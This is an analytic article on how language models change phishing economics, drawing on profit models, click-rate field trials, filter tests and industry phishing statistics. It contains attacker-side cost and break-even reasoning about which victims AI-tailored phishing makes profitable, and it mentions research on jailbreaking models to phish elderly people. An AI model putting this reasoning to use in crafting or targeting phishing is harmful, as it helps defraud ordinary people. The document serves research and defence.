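# How much does AI change the economics of phishing?

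## How does phishing make money, and why might cheap personalization change who is worth attacking?

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to hand over money, passwords or access to a computer system. The message usually comes by email and appears to be from someone the recipient has reason to trust, such as a bank, employer or colleague. Some phishers get victims to send them money directly. Others steal passwords to use or sell, or install ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

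In bulk phishing, the attacker sends the same message to very many people. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to its recipient, for instance by mentioning a current project. In business email compromise (BEC), the attacker poses by email as a colleague, executive or supplier to obtain a payment, and a single success against a large company can bring in millions of dollars.

Language models, the text-generating software behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write and tailor such messages in moments. The effect on phishing depends on four quantities that are easy to confuse: what a message costs, how often people click, how much phishing criminals send, and how much money they steal. Criminals may not steal more money even if each message costs less.

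### The old trade-off

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, *Harvard Business Review*, 2024) describes the phisher's traditional choice as one between "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective". A 2011 estimate by the network company Cisco, reported in eWeek's *Spear Phishing More Profitable Than Mass Spam for Cyber-Criminals*, illustrates that choice. A bulk campaign of a million emails costs $2,000 and finds eight victims who lose $2,000 each, for a profit of $14,000. A targeted campaign of 1,000 emails finds only two victims, but they lose $80,000 each.

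The targeted campaign wins in that example because its victims are rich. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research (2010) explains why they have to be. The paper separates scalable attacks, where doubling the number of targets less than doubles the cost, from attacks that need effort for every target. In both cases, revenue is the number of people attacked, times the share who fall for it, times the average amount taken from each victim. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If that only covered the campaign's costs, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage effort on each target could reach 386 people for the same money, while the spammer reached roughly 900,000 times as many.

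Better messages cannot close a gap of that size. Herley cites an experiment in which targeted phishing fooled 72% of recipients, 4.5 times as many as the 16% fooled by generic phishing. The targeted attacker therefore has to find people who yield far more than average, which is possible only if wealth is concentrated and outsiders can see who has it. Wealth is concentrated, with fewer than 2% of Americans having more than the average. Almost everyone else is therefore a bad target for an attacker who works by hand, which helps explain why so many careless users come to no harm.

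By the same reasoning, a bulk sender should personalize only when the extra revenue per message exceeds the extra cost. The spam campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, so even a 4.5-fold improvement would have justified spending only two or three thousandths of a cent more on each, which is less than any human labour costs. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

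### Labour after the first reply

Many frauds only begin with the first message. A victim who answers an advance-fee letter, the kind that promises a share of a hidden fortune, has to be talked into paying over days or weeks. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats each of those conversations as an investment that may fail. Suppose a fraction *d* of people are viable, meaning that they will eventually pay and leave the scammer a net gain *G*, while a conversation with anyone else loses *C*. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

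d > C / (G + C).

If one person in a hundred is viable, the gain from a success must be at least 99 times the cost of a failure for attacking everyone to break even. A scammer who cannot meet that condition has to be selective. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs. When the viable share falls from 10% to 1%, the most profitable strategy finds about 24 times fewer victims, because there are fewer viable people and the scammer must also pass over many of them who look too much like the rest. Bad luck can also use up an attacker's budget. An attacker who spends $20 per target and succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has about a 60% chance of spending $10,000 before finding a victim.

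Of the scam emails on one website that catalogues them, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and a further 34% named another West African country, although the association with fraud was already notorious. Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that the absurd story helps scammers by screening out people who are unlikely to pay. A more plausible story would draw more replies and even more eventual victims, but it would also draw many people who waste the scammer's time and then back out. The absurd story puts them off before they reply, and the people who still reply are the most likely to pay.

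If conversation were cheap, scammers would have less reason to open with an absurd story. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, argued this in a 2023 essay, reasoning that the labour of persuading people who reply limits scams and that language models can take over that labour. By Herley's inequality, if a success nets $2,000 and each conversation takes $20 of labour, about one in a hundred of the people who reply must pay for the scammer to break even. At 20 cents, one in ten thousand is enough, so the scammer can use a more believable opening and pursue people who are only half-convinced. Some costs would remain, such as recruiting the "money mules" who move stolen funds.

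### The argument that AI ends the trade-off

Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath divide phishing into five phases: collecting targets, collecting information about them, creating the emails, sending them, and validating and improving them. They argue that language models can automate each phase, and that automating all five cuts the cost of an attack by more than 95% with equal or greater success. They predict a sharp rise in both the quantity and quality of phishing, because tailored emails would cost about as much as bulk emails.

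The step from cost to quantity needs a model of profit. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, supply one, with inputs from an experiment on 101 people recruited around universities. Expected revenue from one target is

revenue = m × p × q,

where *m* is the payoff from a successful attack, *p* is the click rate (the share of recipients who follow the link) and *q* is the conversion rate (the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker). The cost of one target is

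cost = wage × time + fixed cost.

The published equation has a minus sign before the fixed cost, but it gives the paper's results only if that sign is a plus. The wage is what the phisher could earn in an ordinary job, so a positive profit means that phishing pays better than that job.

The click rates come from the experiment, which compared a lightly adapted spam message (the control), an email written by human experts, emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and AI emails that a person checked. The other inputs are estimates. The payoff is $136, and the middle value of *q* is 2.35%. Each email has a fixed cost of one cent, because spam filters flag an internet domain after about 100 emails and a new domain costs about $1. The AI emails cost another four cents each in model fees. Human labour per email is 15 minutes for the control, 30 minutes for the expert email and one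 minute for the AI emails.

The hourly profits below are the paper's, for the middle conversion rate and a global average wage of $2.25 an hour. The last column follows from the same inputs. It gives the break-even value, the smallest sum a victim must yield for an attack on that target to pay:

break-even value = (wage × time + fixed cost) / (p × q).

| Type of email | Click rate | Cost per email | Profit per hour | Break-even value |
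|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.5% | $0.57 | –$0.8 | $211 |
| Human expert | 54.2% | $1.14 | $1.2 | $89 |
| AI | 53.8% | $0.09 | $98.0 | $7 |

An expert's email costs about $1.14, which covers half an hour of work at $2.25 an hour plus one cent. With a click rate of 54.2% and a conversion rate of 2.35%, roughly one email in 79 makes money, so each success must bring in $89 to break even. The AI email succeeds about as often but costs under nine cents, so each success needs to bring in only about $7. Personalized phishing can therefore become profitable against people who would yield more than $7 but less than the $89 needed to justify an expert's time.

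Having a person check the AI emails lowers the profit to $39.7 an hour. In the model, skilled labour raises profits when AI is unavailable but reduces them once it is available.

These inputs roughly support the essay's cost figure. The AI email is 92% cheaper than the expert's at the global wage and 96% cheaper at the US average of $34.55 an hour. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, separately estimates a cost of the same order, around three cents per email, for automated personalization in a large field experiment.

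The attacker also has to build the AI system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours of work at $62 an hour, or $16,120. At the middle conversion rate, the attacker recovers that sum after emailing 9,878 people. The number is 2,832 at a conversion rate of 7.9% and 45,860 at 0.6%. They also say that AI overtakes human experts in groups of around 5,000 people, whatever the conversion rate, but their own inputs do not support this. AI saves about $1.05 per email at the global wage, so it takes some 15,500 emails to recover the development cost. The 5,000 figure appeared earlier in a 2024 preprint by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which used a Russian wage of $5.47, but even those inputs give about 6,200.

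The best-known number from this work is that AI raises the profitability of phishing by "up to 50 times", but neither version specifies which comparison produces it. The nearest match is in the 2024 preprint, where, at the highest conversion rate and the Russian wage, AI makes $338.6 an hour and the human expert makes $6.1, a ratio of about 55. The same comparison in the 2026 version gives 36, and the middle conversion rate gives about 80. The ratio varies this much because it divides by the expert's profit, which is close to zero. The gap is also much smaller per email than per hour. AI earns $1.63 per email, less than three times the expert's roughly $0.60, and most of its hourly gain comes from sending 60 emails in the time a person needs for two.

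### How well the model holds up

The weakest part of the model is its treatment of bulk mail. It assumes 15 minutes of labour for every recipient of the control email, although bulk phishing sends one text to the whole list. If those 15 minutes are spread over many thousands of people, only the one-cent fixed cost per recipient remains. Bulk mail then breaks even at a payoff of about $3.70, lower than AI spear phishing. At the assumed $136 payoff, it makes a profit of $0.36 per recipient instead of a loss, compared with $1.63 for AI. AI therefore earns about 4.6 times as much from the same list, which is a large advantage but far less than 50 times.

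AI is clearly better for an attacker who is short of good addresses, but bulk mail is better for one who is short of money, because it returns about $37 for each dollar spent and AI returns about $20. Much of the AI email's estimated cost is one minute of human time, although Heiding and colleagues also describe the process as fully automatic. Without that minute, the AI email costs five cents and its break-even value is about $4, close to that of bulk mail. In that case, the prediction in the *Harvard Business Review* is nearly right about break-even values, though a tailored message still costs five times as much to send as a bulk one.

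The comparison probably also understates AI's advantage, because the control email's click rate was higher than bulk phishing would usually get. Heiding and colleagues had expected less than 5%, and they dropped control messages that spam filters blocked in pilot tests. If bulk mail had a 5% click rate, AI phishing would earn about 11 times as much per recipient.

The human experts wrote one email, an invitation to join a research project, and sent it to everyone in their group of about 25, but the cost model counts 30 minutes of work for each recipient. Dividing that half-hour across the group brings the cost below six cents per email, which is cheaper than the AI. Heiding and colleagues argue that a single email works only because everyone in the group belonged to a university, and that a mixed population would need many versions. They also timed themselves researching and writing to four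 people individually, and each took about 34 minutes. Half an hour is therefore a reasonable estimate for an individually tailored email, but the experiment did not measure how often people click on such emails when humans write them.

Two other inputs come from outside the study of crime. Since nobody has published a credible conversion rate for phishing, Heiding and colleagues use rates from legitimate online marketing of 0.6% (real estate), 2.35% (the median across industries) and 7.9% (food and beverages). They acknowledge that the true rate could be higher if people who fall for the email are easy to exploit further, or lower if they notice the deception on the next page. The $136 payoff comes from a web page that aggregates security vendors' phishing statistics. Using it requires assuming, as the paper states, that the figure is unbiased and that rich targets are as easy to fool as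 poor ones.

Heiding and colleagues claim that the conversion rate changes how much profit each method makes but not how the methods rank by profit. This is true when the comparison is with their own control group, but not when the labour for bulk mail is spread across many emails. In that case, at the US wage and the lowest conversion rate, AI phishing loses about 19 cents per email while bulk mail makes eight cents.

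The model also leaves out the time an attacker spends after the click, and the paper acknowledges that this probably makes its profit estimates too high. Herley's point about labour applies here too. At the US wage, three and a half minutes of human attention per click would wipe out the AI email's profit. At the global wage, it would take about 80 minutes, which is enough time for a simple password theft but perhaps too little for a long con. Automating the follow-up as well would avoid this problem, but the experiment stopped at the click.

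The payoff and the click rate also change when many attackers adopt the same method. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits may last only until people adapt. Herley had earlier described how competition among criminals also puts pressure on profits, because mass production turns stolen passwords and hijacked computers into commodities, and their price falls as the supply grows.

With bulk mail's costs corrected, the model can be used to estimate which victims are worth a tailored message. An attacker with a fixed list can send everyone the same email or tailor each one. At the global wage, tailoring by hand beats bulk mail only when a victim yields more than about $112. With AI the threshold is about $8, or about $20 if tailoring raises clicks by a factor of only 2.4, as BIFOLD reports. At the US wage, the thresholds are about $1,700 by hand and $60 with AI. The people between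 the hand and AI thresholds are ordinary account holders, whom spear phishers had good reason to ignore. For more valuable victims, the cost of writing hardly matters. An expert's email to someone who would yield $10,000 already returned about $127 on average for $1.14 of effort, and AI saves roughly a dollar of that effort. Business email compromise aimed at large payments belongs in this upper range, where skilled human labour was profitable before language models existed.

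## Do people fall for AI-written phishing more often?

Researchers measure click rates by sending people harmless imitations of phishing emails. The share of recipients who clicked on emails that AI wrote without human help ranged from about 4% to 54% across these trials. The range is wide because the trials differ in who the recipients were, what they expected and what the emails offered. A click rate therefore means little without a comparison email sent to similar people under the same conditions.

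### Small trials with volunteers

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, recruited 112 people around Harvard and emailed each an offer of a Starbucks gift card. One group got a version written by OpenAI's GPT-4, another a version by human experts, and a third a GPT-4 version that experts had improved. A control group got an existing scam email on the same theme. The results are ranges because 35 people never answered the follow-up message and may not have been reading their email. The low figure counts everyone, and the high figure leaves them out. GPT-4's email drew clicks from 30–44% of its group, the experts' from 69–79%, the edited version from 43–81% and the scam email from 19–28%.

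In the *Harvard Business Review*, Heiding and colleagues gave only the midpoints: 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the experts and 62% for the edited emails. They also put the success rate of "AI-automated" phishing at 60% and called it comparable to that of human experts. That figure is close to the rate for the edited emails, but the automated ones succeeded half as often as the experts'.

In Heiding and colleagues' later 101-person trial, which supplies the click rates for their profit model, the gap between AI and expert emails had closed. The AI emails drew clicks from 14 of 26 people (54%) and the experts' emails from 13 of 24 (54%). AI emails that a person had checked drew clicks from 14 of 25 (56%), and the control email from 3 of 26 (12%). With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 71% for the AI emails and from 4% to 29% for the control. The AI emails clearly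 beat the control email, but it is much less certain that they equalled the experts' emails, since the data would also fit a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction.

A formatting mistake may have raised the click rate for the experts' emails. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link accidentally extended over the last 25 words of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended (38%). Heiding and colleagues note that the difference may be due to chance.

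The recruits had also agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card or donation. They had therefore signed up for unfamiliar emails about their own interests, which probably raised click rates most for the tailored emails. They had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and the AI system used those answers, which an attacker may not have, to find the right person online.

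The whole control group received the same message about a research workshop, so the 12% baseline depends on how appealing that message was. The story in a phishing message can matter as much as whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing simulations, describes an experiment by Goel, Williams and Dincelli, who sent imitation phishing to 7,225 undergraduates in 2017 or earlier. A threat about course registration drew in 37.3% of recipients, against an average of 13.3% across the experiment's eight conditions.

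People now cite the 54% and 12% as facts about phishing in general. In ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*, the software company Kaseya gives them as the click rates of AI-generated and standard malicious emails. A trial on a different group of people, Heiding and Lermen's *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), found a rate far below 54%. It sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California. Twelve people clicked, each on one email, which is 11% of the people and 4.5% of the emails. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and got up to three within a few days, which may have made them careful. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether human-written emails would have done better or worse.

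### A field trial on 7,741 university employees

The best evidence comes from the field experiment in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which is also behind BIFOLD's cost estimate. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran it as part of the phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The recipients were researchers, administrators, technicians and student employees who had not volunteered and could not opt out.

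Czybik and colleagues first searched the web for each employee's email address. They found public information on 4,010 people, which they needed to tailor emails. AI tailored emails to 3,310 of these people, and a senior security researcher tailored emails to another 100. The remaining 600, along with the 3,731 people the search found nothing public about, got one of two generic emails, either an AI-written invitation to a staff survey or a human-written password-reset message from the university's earlier training.

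The click rate was 10.0% for AI-tailored emails, 24.2% for human-tailored emails, 3.7% for the generic AI email and 4.1% for the generic human one. The small difference between the two generic emails favours the human one but is well within chance, so AI made generic phishing no more effective.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization "almost triples the click rate", and BIFOLD described the emails as three times as effective in its announcement. But most of the people counted in the generic figures had no public information online, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as seldom using their university address. The detailed results allow a fairer comparison. The rates below are shares of emails delivered, so the first is slightly higher than the published 10.0%, which is a share of emails sent.

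| Recipients | Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With public information | AI, tailored | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| With public information | Human, tailored | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| With public information | AI, generic | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| With public information | Human, generic | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Without public information | AI, generic | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Without public information | Human, generic | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

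Among people with public information, the two generic emails had a combined click rate of 5.9%. AI tailoring raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8, or 1.5 compared with the generic AI email alone. The first increase is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The second is less certain because it is based on 18 clicks, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in 15 if tailoring had no effect.

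The paper also gives a more exact multiple, 2.74, for "users with public information". This number matches the click rate of all tailored emails divided by the click rate of all generic emails, so it includes the far more successful emails that a human tailored and the thousands of people without public information.

Earlier training at the same university also points to a smaller effect. In 2024, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff fell for two human-written password emails, so the generic message in the experiment may have done worse because employees had already learned to recognize it. The tailored emails also had different subjects, mostly conferences, collaborations and seminars, which may explain some of their advantage. The experiment can't separate the effect of those subjects from the effect of personal details.

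### What an extra click costs

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 researching and writing 4,010 tailored emails, or three cents per email. If tailoring raises the click rate from 3.9%, the average for all generic emails, to 10.0%, an attacker gets 6.1 extra clicks per 100 emails and pays about $0.49 for each. Among people with public information about them, each extra click costs $0.66 compared with both generic emails combined, or $0.84 compared with the generic AI email alone.

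The corrected price is up to 70% higher but still small. At the profit model's middle conversion rate, one extra paying victim costs between $21 and $36, against an assumed payoff of $136. So tailoring would still be profitable if the experiment overstated its effect by half, as long as the assumed conversion rate and payoff are roughly right.

Human tailoring was also cheaper here than in the profit model, because the researcher spent seven minutes on each person (five looking them up and two writing) rather than the half-hour that Heiding and colleagues assume. At the global average wage, seven minutes cost 26 cents, or $1.43 per extra click over the generic emails. At the US average wage, each extra click costs about $22. AI is cheaper in both cases, but the human fooled 2.3 times as many people from the same number of targets, which matters more to an attacker with a short list of valuable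 victims.

AI may have done as well as experts in the 101-person trial partly because those experts wrote one email for a whole group, while the researcher in Braunschweig wrote a separate one for each person. The AI models also differed. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024. Czybik and colleagues used small open models, with between three and 14 billion parameters, that ran on a single graphics card, because they had to protect employees' data and were imitating an attacker who avoids commercial services for fear of detection.

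Stronger models would probably have done better. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than the local models had. They treat the human result as an upper bound on what stronger models could achieve, but that result comes from one researcher spending seven minutes per target, and a model could surpass it.

Surprisingly, the small models' tailored emails worked least well on people with the most information online, who clicked on only 6.3% of them. People with little or a moderate amount of information online clicked on 12.7% and 12.1%. When given more material, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details, which made the emails vaguer and may explain the lower click rate. People with long public profiles may also be warier in general, although they clicked on generic emails only slightly less often than other groups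 did.

A survey supports the idea that details help only when they fit. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 US workers simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of information about their jobs. With each additional level, the odds that workers said they would click rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Workers explained that details matching their role made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones made them suspicious. However, they knew that every message was phishing, and survey answers are a poor guide to what people do in a busy inbox.

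The Braunschweig employees had been warned too. A week before the emails began, they all received training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them, so the Braunschweig click rates are probably all too low for an ordinary workplace. The warning's effect on the ratio between tailored and generic emails is less clear. It may have helped employees spot password scams more than fake conference invitations, in which case it exaggerated the benefit of tailoring.

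### Does AI write better phishing than people do?

Larger trials have compared human and AI writing without tailoring the emails to individuals. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested 9,129 employees of a large public university with emails that seemed to come from inside the organization. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote emails on three subjects from the same brief. The researchers then adjusted the human versions to match the AI versions in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalization. The AI emails were about as effective as the human ones overall and significantly more effective on one subject, a coming solar eclipse. Because the two versions differed in little except wording, the trial suggests that wording alone seldom matters much once the writing is competent.

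Weinz and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 36,699 recipients in three organizations. Czybik and colleagues report that more than 30% of recipients clicked in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and that the AI emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing.

Security companies' own tests suggest that AI has improved relative to people at writing phishing emails. SecurityWeek reports that in IBM's 2023 test, 14% of recipients clicked on a human-written email and 11% clicked on an AI-written one. In Hoxhunt's tests, AI emails were 31% less effective than those of the company's own expert attackers in 2023, but 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells phishing training and so benefits from alarming results, but the results of the two Harvard trials changed in the same direction.

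All these click trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do. Newer research has tended to measure people's opinions of emails rather than whether they click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, asked people how suspicious they found AI-written emails and real phishing emails, because sending tailored attacks to their actual targets raises ethical problems.

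*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on the stage of a scam after first contact. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with a human partner and an AI partner, without being told which was which. Both partners followed an agenda based on real romance scams and ended with a request. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human, which would be ten people and four. The human partners came from a university and were not practised fraudsters, so the experiment does not show that AI outperforms professional scammers, but it does suggest that AI can take over some of the persuasion.

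### Can filters stop the emails?

A click rate among delivered emails overstates an attacker's success if filters stop many of the emails first. In the Braunschweig trial, the university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter. Czybik and colleagues tested the defences separately, and the university's commercial filter and security system flagged only one of 3,949 emails. A long campaign would be easier to catch than this result suggests. For example, once someone noticed that the sender names repeated, they could have used those names to block the remaining emails.

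Heiding and colleagues got a much better result by asking a language model to rate how suspicious each email was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. It caught all 301 AI-written emails but only 81% of ordinary phishing, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix. The result depended even more on the choice of model, as GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to real people.

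A test on 18 legitimate emails is too small to show that such a filter would be usable. A filter that wrongly blocks as many as 15% of legitimate emails could still block none in a sample of 18. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of all email is phishing. At that share, a filter that wrongly blocks even 1% of legitimate emails would block about as many legitimate emails as phishing emails.

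Cost is another obstacle, because a defender has to screen all incoming mail. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening costs $3.36 to $8.94 per 1,000 emails with three newer models. If 1% of those emails are phishing, the defender pays 34 to 89 cents for each phishing email screened, while the attacker paid three to five cents to produce it. Whether screening is worthwhile depends on which click rate is right. With the profit model's payoff and middle conversion rate, an unfiltered AI-tailored email costs its recipients an average of about $1.72 at the volunteers' 54% click rate and 33 cents at the 10.4% rate from Braunschweig.

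## Did phishing surge after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Eleven months later, SlashNext (2023), which sells anti-phishing software, reported that malicious phishing emails had risen by 1,265% from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. Credential phishing (attempts to steal passwords) had risen by 967%. Over that period, the company counted an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day.

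A rise of 1,265% means nearly fourteen times as many emails. SlashNext's chief executive, Patrick Harr, said that such growth around the time of ChatGPT's launch "is not a coincidence", and that the company had found in its research that criminals were using such tools to write BEC and other phishing emails. The announcement also promotes SlashNext's own product, which uses generative AI to detect attacks. The trade press repeated the claim. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Report Links ChatGPT to 1265% Rise in Phishing Emails* included both the figure and the company's explanation.

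### What the 1,265% figure leaves out

The growth figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much mail SlashNext examined. A security company counts what its software catches for its customers, so the count goes up when the company signs more customers or its software gets better at recognizing phishing, even if criminals send no more than before. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* points out that SlashNext did not disclose how much mail it examined. People send around 350 billion emails a day, so if SlashNext scanned 1% of them, its 31,000 attacks would be about one email in 113,000. Osterman Research otherwise accepts the findings, including the claim that chatbots have made BEC easier.

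SlashNext's sample was probably small. Its count averaged 31,000 a day, while the *Q3 2023 Phishing and Malware Report* from Vade, another email-security company, counts 493.2 million phishing emails in the third quarter of 2023, or more than five million a day. If SlashNext's count grew at a steady rate, it rose from roughly 5,000 a day in the first quarter of the period to 74,000 a day in the last. A few large new customers could account for much of that increase.

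A single active gang could also cause a surge. In the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, the security company Fortra reports that BEC attacks asking for a wire transfer rose by 136% in one quarter. Fortra attributes the increase to one group, which it calls Scripted Sparrow.

Other companies also recorded growth in 2023, though much less of it. Vade's total rose 173% from the second quarter to the third. Cofense, which sells phishing defences, found 85% more technical traces of credential phishing in the third quarter of 2023 than a year earlier, compared with the 967% increase SlashNext reported since the fourth quarter of 2022. Phishing email may well have increased that year, but estimates this far apart probably reflect each company's customers and methods more than what criminals did.

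The timing is weak evidence too. ChatGPT was available throughout both quarters that Vade compares, so its launch cannot explain why the count nearly tripled between them. Even a rise that began on the day of the launch would not show whether people or AI wrote the emails, and SlashNext's announcement does not estimate how many were written by AI.

### Counts of phishing sites

APWG counts distinct phishing sites, which it calls attacks. Its members and the public send it the phishing emails and web addresses, so its figures do not depend on one company's customers. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* gives a total of 1,350,037 for that quarter. The count reached a record 1,624,144 in the first quarter of 2023, then fell to 1,286,208 in the second and 999,956 in the third, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023*. The number of reported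 sites therefore fell by 26% over the period in which SlashNext reported a fourteenfold rise. The number of distinct subject lines in reported emails, which APWG treated as a rough proxy for the amount of phishing, fell by 63%.

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2023* gives a lower total for the fourth quarter of 2022, 888,585, which would turn the 26% fall into a 13% rise. This appears to be a mistake, because the monthly counts for that quarter add up to 1,350,037.

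The yearly totals come from APWG, APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024) and the report for the end of 2025:

| Year | Phishing sites reported to APWG |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 779,200 |
| 2020 | 1,845,814 |
| 2021 | 2,847,773 |
| 2022 | 4,744,699 |
| 2023 | 4,987,809 |
| 2024 | 3.76 million |
| 2025 | 3.8 million |

The count grew sixfold from 2019 to 2022, almost entirely before criminals had ChatGPT, and in 2025 it was a fifth lower than in 2022. The early growth complicates any before-and-after comparison, because some further increase after 2022 would have been likely even without AI.

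The count began to rise again in 2026. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* gives 971,181 sites for the first quarter and 1,069,681 for the second. June's 425,808 was the highest monthly total since April 2023. The second-quarter total was still 5% below that of the same quarter in 2025.

These figures rule out a fourteenfold rise in reported sites, but not a large rise in emails. Thousands of web addresses can lead to one site, and a criminal can advertise it in any number of messages. Counts of sites and emails sometimes move in opposite directions. Microsoft's count of phishing emails fell from 2.7 billion in April 2026 to 2.4 billion in June, according to figures quoted in KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026), while APWG's monthly count of sites rose by 31%.

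The number of phishing sites also depends on how easily criminals can get web domains. APWG attributes part of the fall in 2023 to Freenom, which stopped giving away domains that January. In earlier years, about 14% of phishing attacks used Freenom's domains, so losing all of them would explain only about half of the fall from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023.

Some reports also never reach APWG because some major email providers deliver phishing emails to their users and then block those users from forwarding them to APWG, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2024*. APWG called this problem recent in August 2024, so it is a poor explanation for the fall in 2023, but it may be hiding growth since then. When the number of distinct subject lines dropped 45% in the last quarter of 2025, APWG again pointed to blocked reports.

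Some phishing has also moved to the phone. OpSec Security, an APWG member, recorded nearly 260% more voice phishing at the end of 2023 than a year earlier. The reasons it gives have little to do with AI. Email filters had improved, and banks had started to require login codes, which a caller can talk a victim into reading out.

The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* statistics are a second series, compiled from several feeds of phishing reports. They show a similar trend to APWG's for 2023. In the center's data, phishing peaked around the start of that year and then declined, with the count falling from 462,293 attacks in May–July to 368,377 in August–October.

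After that the two series diverge. The Cybercrime Information Center counted about 1.35 million attacks in May to July 2025, nearly three times as many as in the same months of 2023. In 2026, it counted 1,028,332 from February to April and 1,450,117 from May to July. The last figure is 41% above the previous quarter but only 7% above the same months of 2025, which means much of the recent jump was a rebound.

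APWG's count for the second quarter fell 17% between 2023 and 2026, while the center's count for May to July roughly tripled. The two may differ because the center received more data, since the number of reports in its feeds grew two and a half times. But more phishing would also produce more reports, so this growth doesn't show which count is more accurate. If the center's count is right, reported phishing has grown substantially since 2023, but most of the growth came well after ChatGPT's first year.

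### How much phishing does AI write?

Researchers can also estimate what share of malicious emails AI wrote. The most careful attempt, *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. It estimates that by the end of that period, AI was writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of BEC emails.

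Researchers can't directly check whether AI wrote a criminal's email, because "we can only see the attack", as Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, said in Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers*. Hao and colleagues therefore used emails from before ChatGPT's release as a control. People almost certainly wrote those emails, so the share that a detector attributes to AI shows how often it mistakes human writing for AI. AI use rose steadily after the release according to all three detectors. The published estimates are minimums because they come from the detector that made this mistake least often. However, human writing may have changed since 2022, which would make the old emails a less reliable control for those from 2025.

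Baker and Cartier (2026), in *Phishing Trends Report*, give very different figures for customers of their company, Hoxhunt. Signs of AI appeared in fewer than 5% of phishing emails each month for most of 2025. The share rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January 2026.

| | Hao and colleagues | Baker and Cartier |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | Spam and BEC that Barracuda detected | Phishing that got past filters and that employees reported |
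| Evidence of AI | Wording, judged by trained detectors | Polished text, page design and comments in the underlying code |
| April 2025 | At least 51% of spam, 14% of BEC | Under 5% |
| December 2025 | No estimate | 56% |

The two results for April 2025 can both be right. The 51% is a share of all spam, including plain advertising, rather than phishing alone. Filters may also have stopped many of the AI-written emails before Hoxhunt's users could report them. The methods also differ. A detector trained on wording can pick up a plain-text email that a criminal asked AI to tidy, whereas Hoxhunt's analysts looked largely for features of AI-made templates, such as rounded buttons, emojis and code comments reading "Main Content".

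Relying on template features may also have made the December jump look more sudden than it was. Many criminals buy phishing kits. If the maker of a popular kit used AI to redesign its templates, thousands of emails would show signs of AI at once. The November sample was also smaller than the later ones, although its 4% figure matched earlier months.

Hoxhunt benefits from alarm about phishing, but its chief executive, Mika Aalto, criticizes the industry's "alarmist messaging around AI threats" in SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*. Even so, Baker and Cartier refer to a "dozens-fold post-ChatGPT increase" in malicious messages reaching filters. They give no source for this increase, which would be larger than the one SlashNext reported.

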